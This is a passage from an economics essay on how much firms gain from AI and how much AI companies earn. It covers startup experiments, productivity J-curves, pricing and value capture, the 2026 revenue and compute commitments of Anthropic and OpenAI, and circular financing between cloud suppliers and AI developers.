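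Besides organisation, firms were held back by work that depended on other people's time. The treated firms' extra tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models. These firms did no more customer interviews or investor pitches than the control group, so that work remained as slow as before.

The revenue result is the most striking and also the least certain. The largest gains were among the top 10% of firms, and large gains at a few firms can raise the average a lot. Suppose 90 of 100 startups earn $2,000 each and the other ten earn $50,000 each. If only those ten grow, to $111,000 each, average revenue is 1.9 times as high. Less successful firms also gained in the actual experiment, but a typical founder shouldn't expect sales to double. Early sales also start from a very low base, and one firm went from nothing to $40,000 during the programme.

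Kim and colleagues also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Over 2.7 uses, that compounds to about 1.9 times, so it is the same result in another form. The 26% estimate holds only if the workshops raised revenue solely by increasing the number of uses. But case studies of successful companies might also have taught founders something about pricing or choosing customers.

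The programme measured results over ten weeks and relied partly on the founders' own reports. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem* objects that the researchers counted completed tasks but not errors. One startup used an AI agent to write plans for clinical trials, where misreading a regulation could be very costly. One such mistake could outweigh the benefit of completing 12% more tasks, and it might not show up within ten weeks.

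An earlier experiment in Kenya had a less encouraging result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether AI could help small business owners in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), 640 entrepreneurs took part, and the assistant was GPT-4, available through WhatsApp. It made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well earned 15% more revenue and those who had been doing badly earned 8% less. Advice from a chatbot evidently leaves the owner to judge which suggestions are good. In the startup experiment, by contrast, firms with more customers or technical founders at the start did not gain more than others, according to Thinking Aides.

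The startups had few employees and no old routines to replace, so their results may not apply to an insurer with thousands of claims handlers. Companies built around AI from the start seem to need fewer people. *AI-Native Firms* found that such startups had 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same age in the same industry, and similar valuations. But valuations reflect what investors expect, and many of these companies have not yet earned the profits that would justify their valuations.

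### Early losses and lasting weak links

Established firms may have to lose money before they gain from adoption. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's argument for this pattern, which they call the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a technology with many uses, it takes people off their normal work to retrain, reorganise and experiment. Their wages appear as costs, but accounts and statistics don't record what they are building as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, when the new way of working starts to increase output.

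With a lasting weak link, the firm instead gains a little soon after adoption, and then its output stays flat because a task that AI can't do limits it. In the following example, both firms would make 100 units a year without AI. The first spends two years reorganising, while the second only speeds up one task.

| Year | Output of the reorganising firm | Its total gain so far | Output of the firm with a weak link | Its total gain so far |
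|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −10 | 105 | 5 |
| 2 | 90 | −20 | 105 | 10 |
| 3 | 115 | −5 | 105 | 15 |
| 4 | 115 | 10 | 105 | 20 |
| 5 | 115 | 25 | 105 | 25 |

After two years, the reorganising firm seems to have failed. After five, the two firms have gained the same amount, and from then on the reorganising firm gains three times as much each year. A study that ended in the second year would rank the firms in the wrong order. But early losses don't prove that gains will follow, because a firm that reorganised badly would have the same results in its first two years.

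The best evidence for a J-curve with AI comes from American factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on industrial AI for 2017 and 2021. Productivity and profitability fell in the short run, and longer-term gains followed. Factories that adopted AI had more unfinished goods between production stages, bought more robots and cut staff, so the losses reflected real disruption and not just a flaw in the accounts.

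Older businesses lost the most, partly because they struggled to keep up management practices such as monitoring performance and production targets, according to MIT Sloan's summary. McElheran and colleagues attribute about a third of the older plants' losses to abandoning such practices. The data predate ChatGPT and come from production lines, where installing a machine can stop work. An office that adds a chatbot has less to disrupt, so its losses should be smaller, though it may also learn less.

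In the surveys, more firms reported gains in sales per employee than losses, which doesn't look like the bottom of a J-curve. Most of these firms have probably not started reorganising. Baslandze and colleagues found that most AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training, and that spending was generally small. The weak-link path predicts a small gain soon after a firm buys subscriptions, and that gain will stay small unless the firm changes how it works or AI becomes able to do the limiting task.

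Other evidence fits either explanation. Babina and colleagues found that AI investment was associated with productivity growth only in recent years. This could reflect a delay, but AI also improved greatly in those years. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity growth in the national statistics probably reflects causes that predate generative AI.

Researchers could test the two explanations because they lead to different predictions. If the J-curve is right, firms that adopted the same tool earlier should now be doing better than later adopters, even if the tool hasn't improved. If a weak link is the problem, the date of adoption should matter little, and gains should jump when a new model can do the limiting task. A jump could also come from AI chains, which help only once AI is reliable enough. A firm can run a similar test by introducing the tool in different branches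 at different times and comparing their sales, prices and total costs for at least two years.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on AI's returns, which news coverage widely summarised as "95% of AI pilots fail", comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. This was not a random sample of firms or pilots.

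The report found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production successfully. Success meant that users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was about 75%. General-purpose chatbots were much more widely adopted. About 80% of organisations had explored or piloted them, and nearly 40% had deployed them.

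The sample was also small. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three, and 5% of 153 respondents is about eight, so a few different answers could have doubled or halved the success rate.

The report measured returns six months after a pilot. Inference by Sequoia's *The AI Productivity Paradox* argues that this is too early to judge a firm on a J-curve and treats the low returns as an early stage of a longer transition. That may be right, but six months of data can't distinguish a firm that will gain later from one held back by a lasting weak link.

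## Estimating how much of the gain AI companies are paid

A firm that gains from AI keeps whatever part of the gain it doesn't have to pay for. The seller's revenue is therefore

revenue = value created by the automated tasks × share of that value the seller keeps

The value depends mainly on what buyers do with the time they save, and the share depends on what else they could buy.

### From saved time to a price

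Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year and spends 30% of the time on a task that AI halves. The AI frees 15% of the worker's time, for which the employer pays $15,000 a year. If the worker fills that time with equally useful work, the software is worth up to $15,000 a year. If the time goes unused, the software is worth almost nothing. The employer could also cut a job if at least seven people do the same work, because together they would save more than one person's time. If checking the AI's work takes up 5% of the worker's time, the saving falls to $10,000.

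Even when a product saves the buyer the full $15,000, the seller can charge that much only if the buyer has no alternative. If a rival's product saves $12,000 and costs $1,000, the buyer would keep $11,000 by choosing it, so the seller of the better product can charge at most $4,000.

| Best rival product | Most the seller can charge | Share of the $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | 100% |
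| Saves $8,000, costs $1,000 | $8,000 | 53% |
| Saves $12,000, costs $1,000 | $4,000 | 27% |
| Saves $15,000, costs $1,000 | $1,000 | 7% |
| Saves $15,000, costs $300 | $300 | 2% |

The automation is worth the same in every row, but the seller's lead over its rivals changes. An AI company with competitors is paid mostly for that lead. Switching costs help it somewhat, since a buyer who has built software around one model won't move to save a few dollars. The cost of running the model sets a floor on the price. If a year's use takes $600 of computing, the seller can't match a rival's price of $300 for long.

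How a company charges also affects its share of the gain. Under a flat subscription, someone who uses AI all day pays the same as someone who opens it once a week. Metered pricing charges for each token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes), so the bill rises with use. AI companies have been moving their heaviest users to metered pricing. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped letting heavy users of other companies' AI agents rely on its flat-rate subscriptions, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on pricing (Parekh, 2026).

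### Why a plentiful input can earn less

When tasks are weak links for each other, an input can also earn less because it is abundant. In the CES function, the automated tasks' share of income is a·(X/Y)^r, where X is their output and Y is total output. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so the share falls when X grows faster than Y. Jones and Tonetti use the same formula to divide income between machines and people.

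Suppose total output is 100 and the automated tasks earn 30 of it. Their output then rises tenfold while the output of the other tasks stays the same. The results below assume competition, so each unit of a task earns what the last unit adds to total output.

| σ | Total output | Automated tasks' share | Automated tasks' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 116 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 137 | 4% | 5.6 |
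| 1 | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| 2 | 272 | 58% | 156 |

When σ is 0.5, output rises by 37%, but income from the improved tasks falls by 81%. Income from the other tasks, which haven't changed, rises from 70 to 131. A single seller of the improved tasks could prevent this fall in income by holding back supply, but companies competing for customers can't.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, state the same result in terms of prices. The income of AI capital relative to that of labour is proportional to

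(wage ÷ price of AI)^(σ − 1)

where σ now measures how easily AI replaces labour. If AI becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, its income relative to labour's falls by about two thirds when σ is 0.5 and rises tenfold when σ is 2. Bontadini and colleagues warn that short-run data understate how much firms will eventually switch to AI, because firms first have to reorganise. AI's share could therefore stay low for some years and then rise, even without any change in the technology.

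Computers are the best historical example. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones reported that computers' share of US GDP rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s, then fell to 2% over the next 25 years. The quantity of computers grew enormously, but their price fell faster. Jones's May 2026 slides use a broader measure, information technology's share of value added, which also fell by about a third, from a peak of just under 4.5% around 2000 to about 3%.

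Income can still grow while its share of the economy shrinks. The US economy produced about $10 trillion in 2000, so 3% was around $300 billion. Two per cent of a $30 trillion economy is $600 billion, twice as much before adjusting for inflation. But doubling in 25 years is growth of less than 3% a year, which would disappoint anyone who had invested in AI because of its growth in 2026.

The 1990s also show that the early years of a boom can be misleading. Computers' share rose for a decade while their prices fell, because firms were buying them so quickly. An estimate of σ from that decade alone would have been above 1.

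New tasks can offset the decline. Jones and Tonetti describe a model by Benjamin Jones and Liu in which better machines lower capital's share of income and further automation raises it, so the two effects can balance. Firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as a person, so a newly automated task at first brings in nearly as much as the person was paid. That income then shrinks as machines get cheaper. In the example with σ at 0.5, the sellers of automated tasks would have to take over other tasks worth about 24 to get back to an income of 30. AI companies in this position need to keep automating new tasks to maintain their share of the economy.

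### What Anthropic earned

The accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, show more directly what customers pay. The table combines quarterly figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, with half-year and annual totals from Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's prospectus. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated by subtraction.

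| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4bn | – | $5.6bn |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0bn | nearly 50% | $8bn |
| First, 2026 | $4.7bn | about 130% | $19bn |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6bn | 144% | $46bn |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0bn | 47% | $68bn |

Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, and is close to the pace of late 2025. But growth has slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, with revenue rising by nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Anthropic warned investors that it did not expect comparable growth to continue, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

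Most of the slowdown must have come from slower growth in use, because price cuts explain little of it. Nolan reports that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below 144%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth mainly to competition. He says customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's were improving. He also mentions claims that use dips in the third quarter, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth. His explanation fits a market in which companies earn money from their lead over rivals, but one quarter of data isn't enough to distinguish it from other explanations.

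Customers can also pay less without a cut in the price list. In the prospectus, Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, than with Opus 5 (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Customers who switch would have to buy 67% more tasks to keep revenue from them level. With a price elasticity of 0.5, they would buy only 29% more and spend 23% less. With an elasticity of 2, they would buy nearly three times as many and spend 67% more.

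The price elasticity of demand for Anthropic's models can't be estimated from its accounts, because they don't separate growth caused by lower prices from growth caused by better models. Use clearly grew much faster than prices fell in 2026, but the models also became able to do more. The number of customers paying over $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September.

赵 (2026), in *Anthropic业绩"好但不够好*, cites less encouraging data from Ramp, a company that processes business expenses. Its customers' AI use grew fast while their spending on AI was flat at best, because cheap open models had pulled down the average price of a token. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the same quarter, so Ramp's customers can't be typical of Anthropic's. They may be typical of buyers who are willing to use a cheaper model.

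Large customers get a discount in return for promising to spend millions of dollars a year, and AI companies now compete on what happens when a customer uses up the agreed amount. Parekh, summarising a report by The Information, writes that Anthropic then ends the discount, so the customer must negotiate a new contract or pay more, while OpenAI has been cutting prices to win business. A company short of computing power can be strict because it can sell the capacity to another customer. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that demand exceeded its computing power, and its prices may come under more pressure once it has enough.

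### Run-rate and actual revenue

News reports often describe AI companies by their run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic usually multiplies its latest month by twelve, so its run-rate of $65 billion at the end of July 2026 implies revenue of about $5.4 billion for that month. The run-rate had risen about sixfold in the previous seven months. Using the first reports of third-quarter revenue, 赵 estimates that it grew 3.4% to 6.6% a month in August and September, which would put it at $69 billion to $74 billion at the end of September.

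In the twelve months to September, however, Anthropic's sales were about $35 billion. The run-rate was roughly twice as high because 81% of those sales came in the last two quarters. The $35 billion is the figure to compare with last year's spending. The run-rate may be more useful for judging whether current customers could pay for next year's computing, though customers on metered prices can cut their use at any time.

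OpenAI is private and doesn't publish accounts. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or about $4.2 billion a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). This was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, so it must have planned for about $62 billion.

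OpenAI replied that its run-rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. This is consistent with the Journal's report, because the third quarter ended just as the flat period began. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the run-rate, which companies can base on a quarter, a month or even a single day. The reported causes were a poorly received model and competition from Anthropic, Google and others, including open models. If that is right, OpenAI's sales stalled even though its AI had become more capable, because customers could find alternatives they preferred.

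The two companies also count sales differently. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Goldman Sachs analysts cited by 赵 explain that Anthropic counts everything these customers pay and records the cloud company's cut as a cost, while OpenAI counts only what it receives. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20 (an assumed figure), Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $80. At that rate, Anthropic's total revenue would be about 10% lower under OpenAI's method.

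### Who pays, and for what

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, $13.1 billion compared with $3.2 billion from subscriptions. The accounts don't break down the metered revenue by type of work. Metered use includes coding agents, but also products that other companies build on Claude, such as customer service bots.

Employers' spending per user is the best clue to how much coding contributes to revenue. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost under $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users who did use it cost about 20 times as much, according to Wallstreetcn. These figures suggest that coding brings in a large part of the revenue, but calculating the share would require knowing how many users of each kind there are.

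Subscription prices also indicate how much buyers must believe they gain. At $75 a month, or $900 a year, software for a worker who costs $100,000 a year pays for itself if it saves 0.9% of their time, or about four minutes a day. An employer might buy it on a hunch, so millions of such subscriptions would be weak evidence that AI helps much with office work. If the software did save the 15% in the earlier example, the seller would receive about 6% of the value.

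Twenty times as much is up to $18,000 a year. For a programmer who costs $200,000 a year, that is 9% of the cost, or the equivalent of about 43 minutes of work a day. An employer would probably notice if it got nothing for that money. Heavy spending on coding is therefore better evidence that the buyer sees a real gain, but it still depends on the buyer's judgment. Programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

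According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson described "a small cohort of power users" who have AI agents do whole sequences of work, while many businesses still use AI in minimal ways. If AI companies' revenue comes mostly from that small group, it could grow a great deal as other businesses follow, or level off if the power users' work is unusually easy to automate.

Revenue is concentrated among companies as well as individuals. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. A company that spends so much is probably selling products built on Claude rather than just equipping its own staff. Whether that spending lasts then depends on what its own customers will pay. Suppose a startup charges each user $20 a month for a coding tool and spends $30 a month per user on the model behind it, covering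 the difference with its investors' money. The AI company records $30 of revenue, but each user has shown only that the tool is worth at least $20 to them.

Some revenue is also uncertain because stricter enforcement of usage policies would remove it. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or about $2 billion based on nine months' sales, came from customers it later found had broken its policies.

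### How much is trial spending?

Firms experimenting with AI pay the same prices as firms that have found a lasting use for it, so revenue alone can't separate them. Net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, is a better guide. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This suggests that most of its growth came from existing customers, not new ones trying it out, and firms rarely increase spending that much on an experiment they think has failed.

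However, the figure leaves out individual subscribers. It also compares spending with a time when many customers had barely started, so a firm that went from a pilot in one team to a pilot in nine would show up as 900%. And a firm under pressure to show investors or its board that it uses AI may expand its use before it knows the results. Better evidence would be customers renewing large contracts at similar prices after a year of full use. Few have had time to do so, because four fifths of the past year's revenue came in the last six months.

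Buyers' own results are also inconclusive. The surveys of executives showed small average gains, but the largest survey ended in January 2026, before most of the growth in Anthropic's sales.

Some firms can also spend heavily on AI while the average gain across all firms is small. Suppose 5% of firms gain 10% of their sales and pay 2% of sales for AI, and the others gain nothing and pay nothing. If the firms are of similar size, the average gain is 0.5% of sales, and AI companies receive 0.1% of all sales. The firms that pay gain five times what they spend, but a survey of all firms would still show little effect from AI.

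### Whether the revenue refutes the weak-link view

One version of the weak-link view holds that AI companies can't earn much from software that automates only parts of jobs. Anthropic's sales rose twelvefold in a year, mostly from software that leaves people in their jobs, so this version is now hard to defend.

AI companies' revenue is consistent with the claim that weak links limit the gain in national output. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue multiplied by four, plus OpenAI's annual run-rate, is about $118 billion. Even if every customer were American, this would be about 0.4% of US GDP, well below the 2% gain that Jones and Tonetti calculate for free and unlimited software. The value to users may be several times what they pay, but the accounts don't measure it.

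The pattern of spending mostly fits weak links. Customers pay most for programming, where AI can take over several neighbouring steps and a machine can check much of the result by running it. They pay little for most other office work, where AI helps with separate tasks and people have to check each one. Bontadini and colleagues reach a similar view from different data. Their estimates of how firms have responded to prices point to weak links and too little investment in reorganisation, although the fall in the quality-adjusted price of AI would by itself suggest wide adoption. They caution that a few companies building frontier models dominate such data, so the estimates may not describe ordinary buyers.

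But the weak-link view fits less well with the fact that programmers who used the tools of 2025 published only about 30% more releases, yet their employers went on to pay far more for AI. Later models may have removed more of the bottlenecks, or firms may have valued cheaper or better software, which release counts don't measure. Firms may also have been paying for gains that never came. The weak-link view is consistent with the first two explanations. The payments would count against it only if they lasted while AI still did just a few separable steps.

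A clearer test is whether spending on AI for other office work approaches spending on AI for code. If employers spent $900 a year on each of fifty million office workers, AI companies would receive $45 billion, less than OpenAI's current run-rate. At $18,000 each, they would receive $900 billion, which is more than the gain from free software and would be hard to reconcile with strong weak-link effects. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works across a user's files and applications, in January 2026, and says in its prospectus that customers took it up faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. Nine months later, Enterprise users without Claude Code still cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. Spending on Claude Code also began slowly, so this figure may rise. If it is still near $75 after another year of better agents, AI companies will have to fund their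 next models mainly with revenue from programming and a few similar jobs.

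## Tracing where the money for new compute comes from

Companies can pay for some of the compute behind the next AI models with money that doesn't come from AI customers. A cloud company can build data centres with profits from advertising or online shopping, and a company that investors believe in can sell shares or borrow. Only revenue from AI customers is feedback from automation that has already happened. Advertising profits come from another business, and investors' money depends on what they expect automation to earn later. For some years, investor-funded spending on compute can look the same as a self-funding loop in which AI revenue pays for more compute.

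### Sources and uses in 2026

The companies publish different figures for different periods, so the table only allows a rough comparison.

| Companies and period | Money coming in | Spending | What covered the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to September | $33.2bn revenue | $34.5bn operating costs, of which $18.8bn compute | Nothing needed, because $6.6bn of cash was left over |
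| OpenAI, April to September | About $16.7bn revenue | About $37.7bn operating costs, without share-based pay | Outside investors |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, full year | AI revenue not reported separately | Close to $750bn capital spending | Profits from other businesses, bonds and planned share sales |
| CoreWeave and Applied Digital, one quarter | $0.7bn cash from operations | $8.5bn of property and equipment | Lenders and investors |

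Anthropic's compute and cash figures come from Sacra, which collects data on technology companies. The OpenAI figures are calculated from the quarterly revenue, losses and margins in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because Anthropic's payments for compute are revenue for the cloud companies, which spend part of it on data centres.

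From April to September, Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $45 billion and had operating costs of about $66 billion, so customers covered a little over two thirds of the costs. Anthropic's revenue slightly exceeded its costs, so the whole shortfall was OpenAI's. That share is an upper limit on the feedback from automation, since some customers are startups that pay their AI bills with investors' money.

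### Anthropic's costs

Nolan reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

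Short-term compute made up half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill. If long-term contracts had halved the price of that compute (an assumed discount), Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion instead of a loss. The loss is therefore weak evidence that customers pay too little, but it does show how expensive compute is at short notice. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third.

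The net loss in the headlines was much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that used no cash. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that investors could turn into shares, and the charge reflected the rise in the notes' value as the company became more valuable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, so on balance it had used up only about $10 billion.

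The accounts also give a rough split between serving customers and developing models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half. Of that, $2.4 billion went on answering customers' requests (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Most of the total went to research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.

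After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion of its first-half revenue left. The rest of its compute cost $6.5 billion, and staff, sales and everything else cost about $8 billion, for a total slightly above what it had left. So customers paid for nearly all of the model development in that period. But not all of that development was investment in growth, because a company that stopped developing models would have higher profits for a few months and then lose its lead and its customers.

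This calculation is possible for few other companies. Epoch AI, a research institute, found enough data to break down spending at only three notable AI companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its current costs. By early November 2026 it had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Reports from late October give lower totals, between $475 billion and $800 billion, because they used an earlier version of the prospectus or left out some of the leases.

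Anthropic's committed payments stretch to 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. About $213.8 billion belongs to agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments under contracts that don't fix an amount. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the capacity unused.

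The $69.8 billion is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year until 2030. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its latest pace. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach that level in less than a year. At 10% a quarter, it would take almost three years, which is still soon enough.

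Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that most can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. For now, its revenue could fall while most of its costs stayed fixed.

Anthropic has mostly dealt with this by raising money early. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering*, 2026; the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). The shares rose on the first day, taking the valuation to about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering brought in twelve times as much as nine months of operations had.

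That price depends on profits that Anthropic doesn't yet make. In August, Microsoft was worth $3.7 trillion and had a yearly profit of $133.7 billion, while Alphabet was worth $4.55 trillion and had a yearly profit of $132 billion (Fortune, 2026). At the same ratios, a company worth $1.5 trillion would earn $44 billion to $54 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $10 billion at an annual rate, before share-based pay, the donation charge and tax.

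### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI depends on investors to cover current costs as well as future ones. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Some reports give a loss of $13.5 billion, which includes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Neither loss equals the cash spent, because companies may pay bills earlier or later than they record them.

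According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Even four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total only $40 billion.

Investors have become more cautious. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. That amount would cover less than six months of adjusted losses at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI had also undermined its own forecasts in October, when it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors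 a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

### Profits from search, shops and software

The cloud companies spend the most, and they have large profits from businesses that predate modern AI. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the AI-related capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Axios reported on 30 September that the whole AI buildout was running at 3.6% of GDP, which is about $1.1 trillion a year for the American economy.

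Even these companies can no longer pay for all of it themselves. Free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, was negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in the third quarter. All three were still very profitable, because a company pays for a chip at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The largest cloud companies were also on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). That equals about 40% of the four companies' yearly capital spending, though they also borrow for other purposes.

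AI may also be reducing the profits that pay for it. Google's revenue from search and related products grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first. Google admitted that advertising had slowed because people were reading its AI summaries instead of browsing pages of links. It is now putting more advertisements in the summaries, which may recover some of the revenue.

Only part of this spending supports the next generation of frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest runs other companies' AI and services such as recommendations. Comparing the full $750 billion with the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore exaggerate how far spending exceeds revenue. But excluding the cloud companies' spending would understate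 it, because they build much of the capacity that AI companies rent.

Smaller companies that rent out AI computing have no search or retail business to help fund their spending. International Business Times calculates in *Companies Are Spending Billions To Build Data Centers* (2026) that cash from operations at CoreWeave and Applied Digital covered less than 9% of the property and equipment they bought in their latest reported quarters.

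### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the outside money comes from the companies that sell compute. In circular finance, a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. For example, according to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Microsoft and Google have also invested in Anthropic and sell it compute. All three companies also buy Anthropic's models and compete with it.

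Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends all the money on computing from the cloud company that costs $6 billion to provide. The cloud company records $10 billion of sales and $4 billion of profit, but it has spent a net $6 billion in cash and received shares in return. No outside customer has paid anything yet. If the AI company later sells enough to its own customers, the cloud company will more than recover the $6 billion through its shares, but if the AI company fails, the cloud company will have made a loss instead of a profit.

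The arrangement mainly distorts the supplier's accounts. Its cloud sales look like independent demand, and its shares in the AI company can add to its profit even if it sells none of them. A supplier may also accept a higher share price than other investors would, because it gets some of the money back as sales.

The AI company's own results are distorted much less. It still has to pay for the compute, and the chips do real work. Its revenue from ordinary firms is unaffected, although sales to its own investors deserve a closer look. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, that covers at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and the rest must come from elsewhere.

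Suppliers also lend. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom (which helps make Google's AI chips), $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. It would support Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease computing in dedicated data centres instead of renting it from cloud companies. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes another deal, in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would compensate some lenders if the chips lost too much value. As of June, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. Such a structure can keep debt off the AI company's balance sheet, so an analyst who looks only there may underestimate what the company owes.

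### Investing ahead of revenue

Spending before the revenue arrives isn't by itself a sign of a bubble, because data centres take a long time to build and a company can sell their capacity only once it exists. Anthropic paid heavily for short-term compute in the third quarter because it had not secured enough capacity earlier, and Alphabet reported more demand for its data centres than it could meet. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and Amazon's grew 39% to $46 billion.

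These sales are the best evidence for the optimists, but circular financing weakens it. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute, and OpenAI's $50 billion budget for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Their payments go to many suppliers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, so they can't be tied to any one cloud company's growth. But the combined total, about $22 billion a quarter, is large enough that a good part of the cloud companies' growth could depend on these two customers, one of which relies on investors' money to pay.

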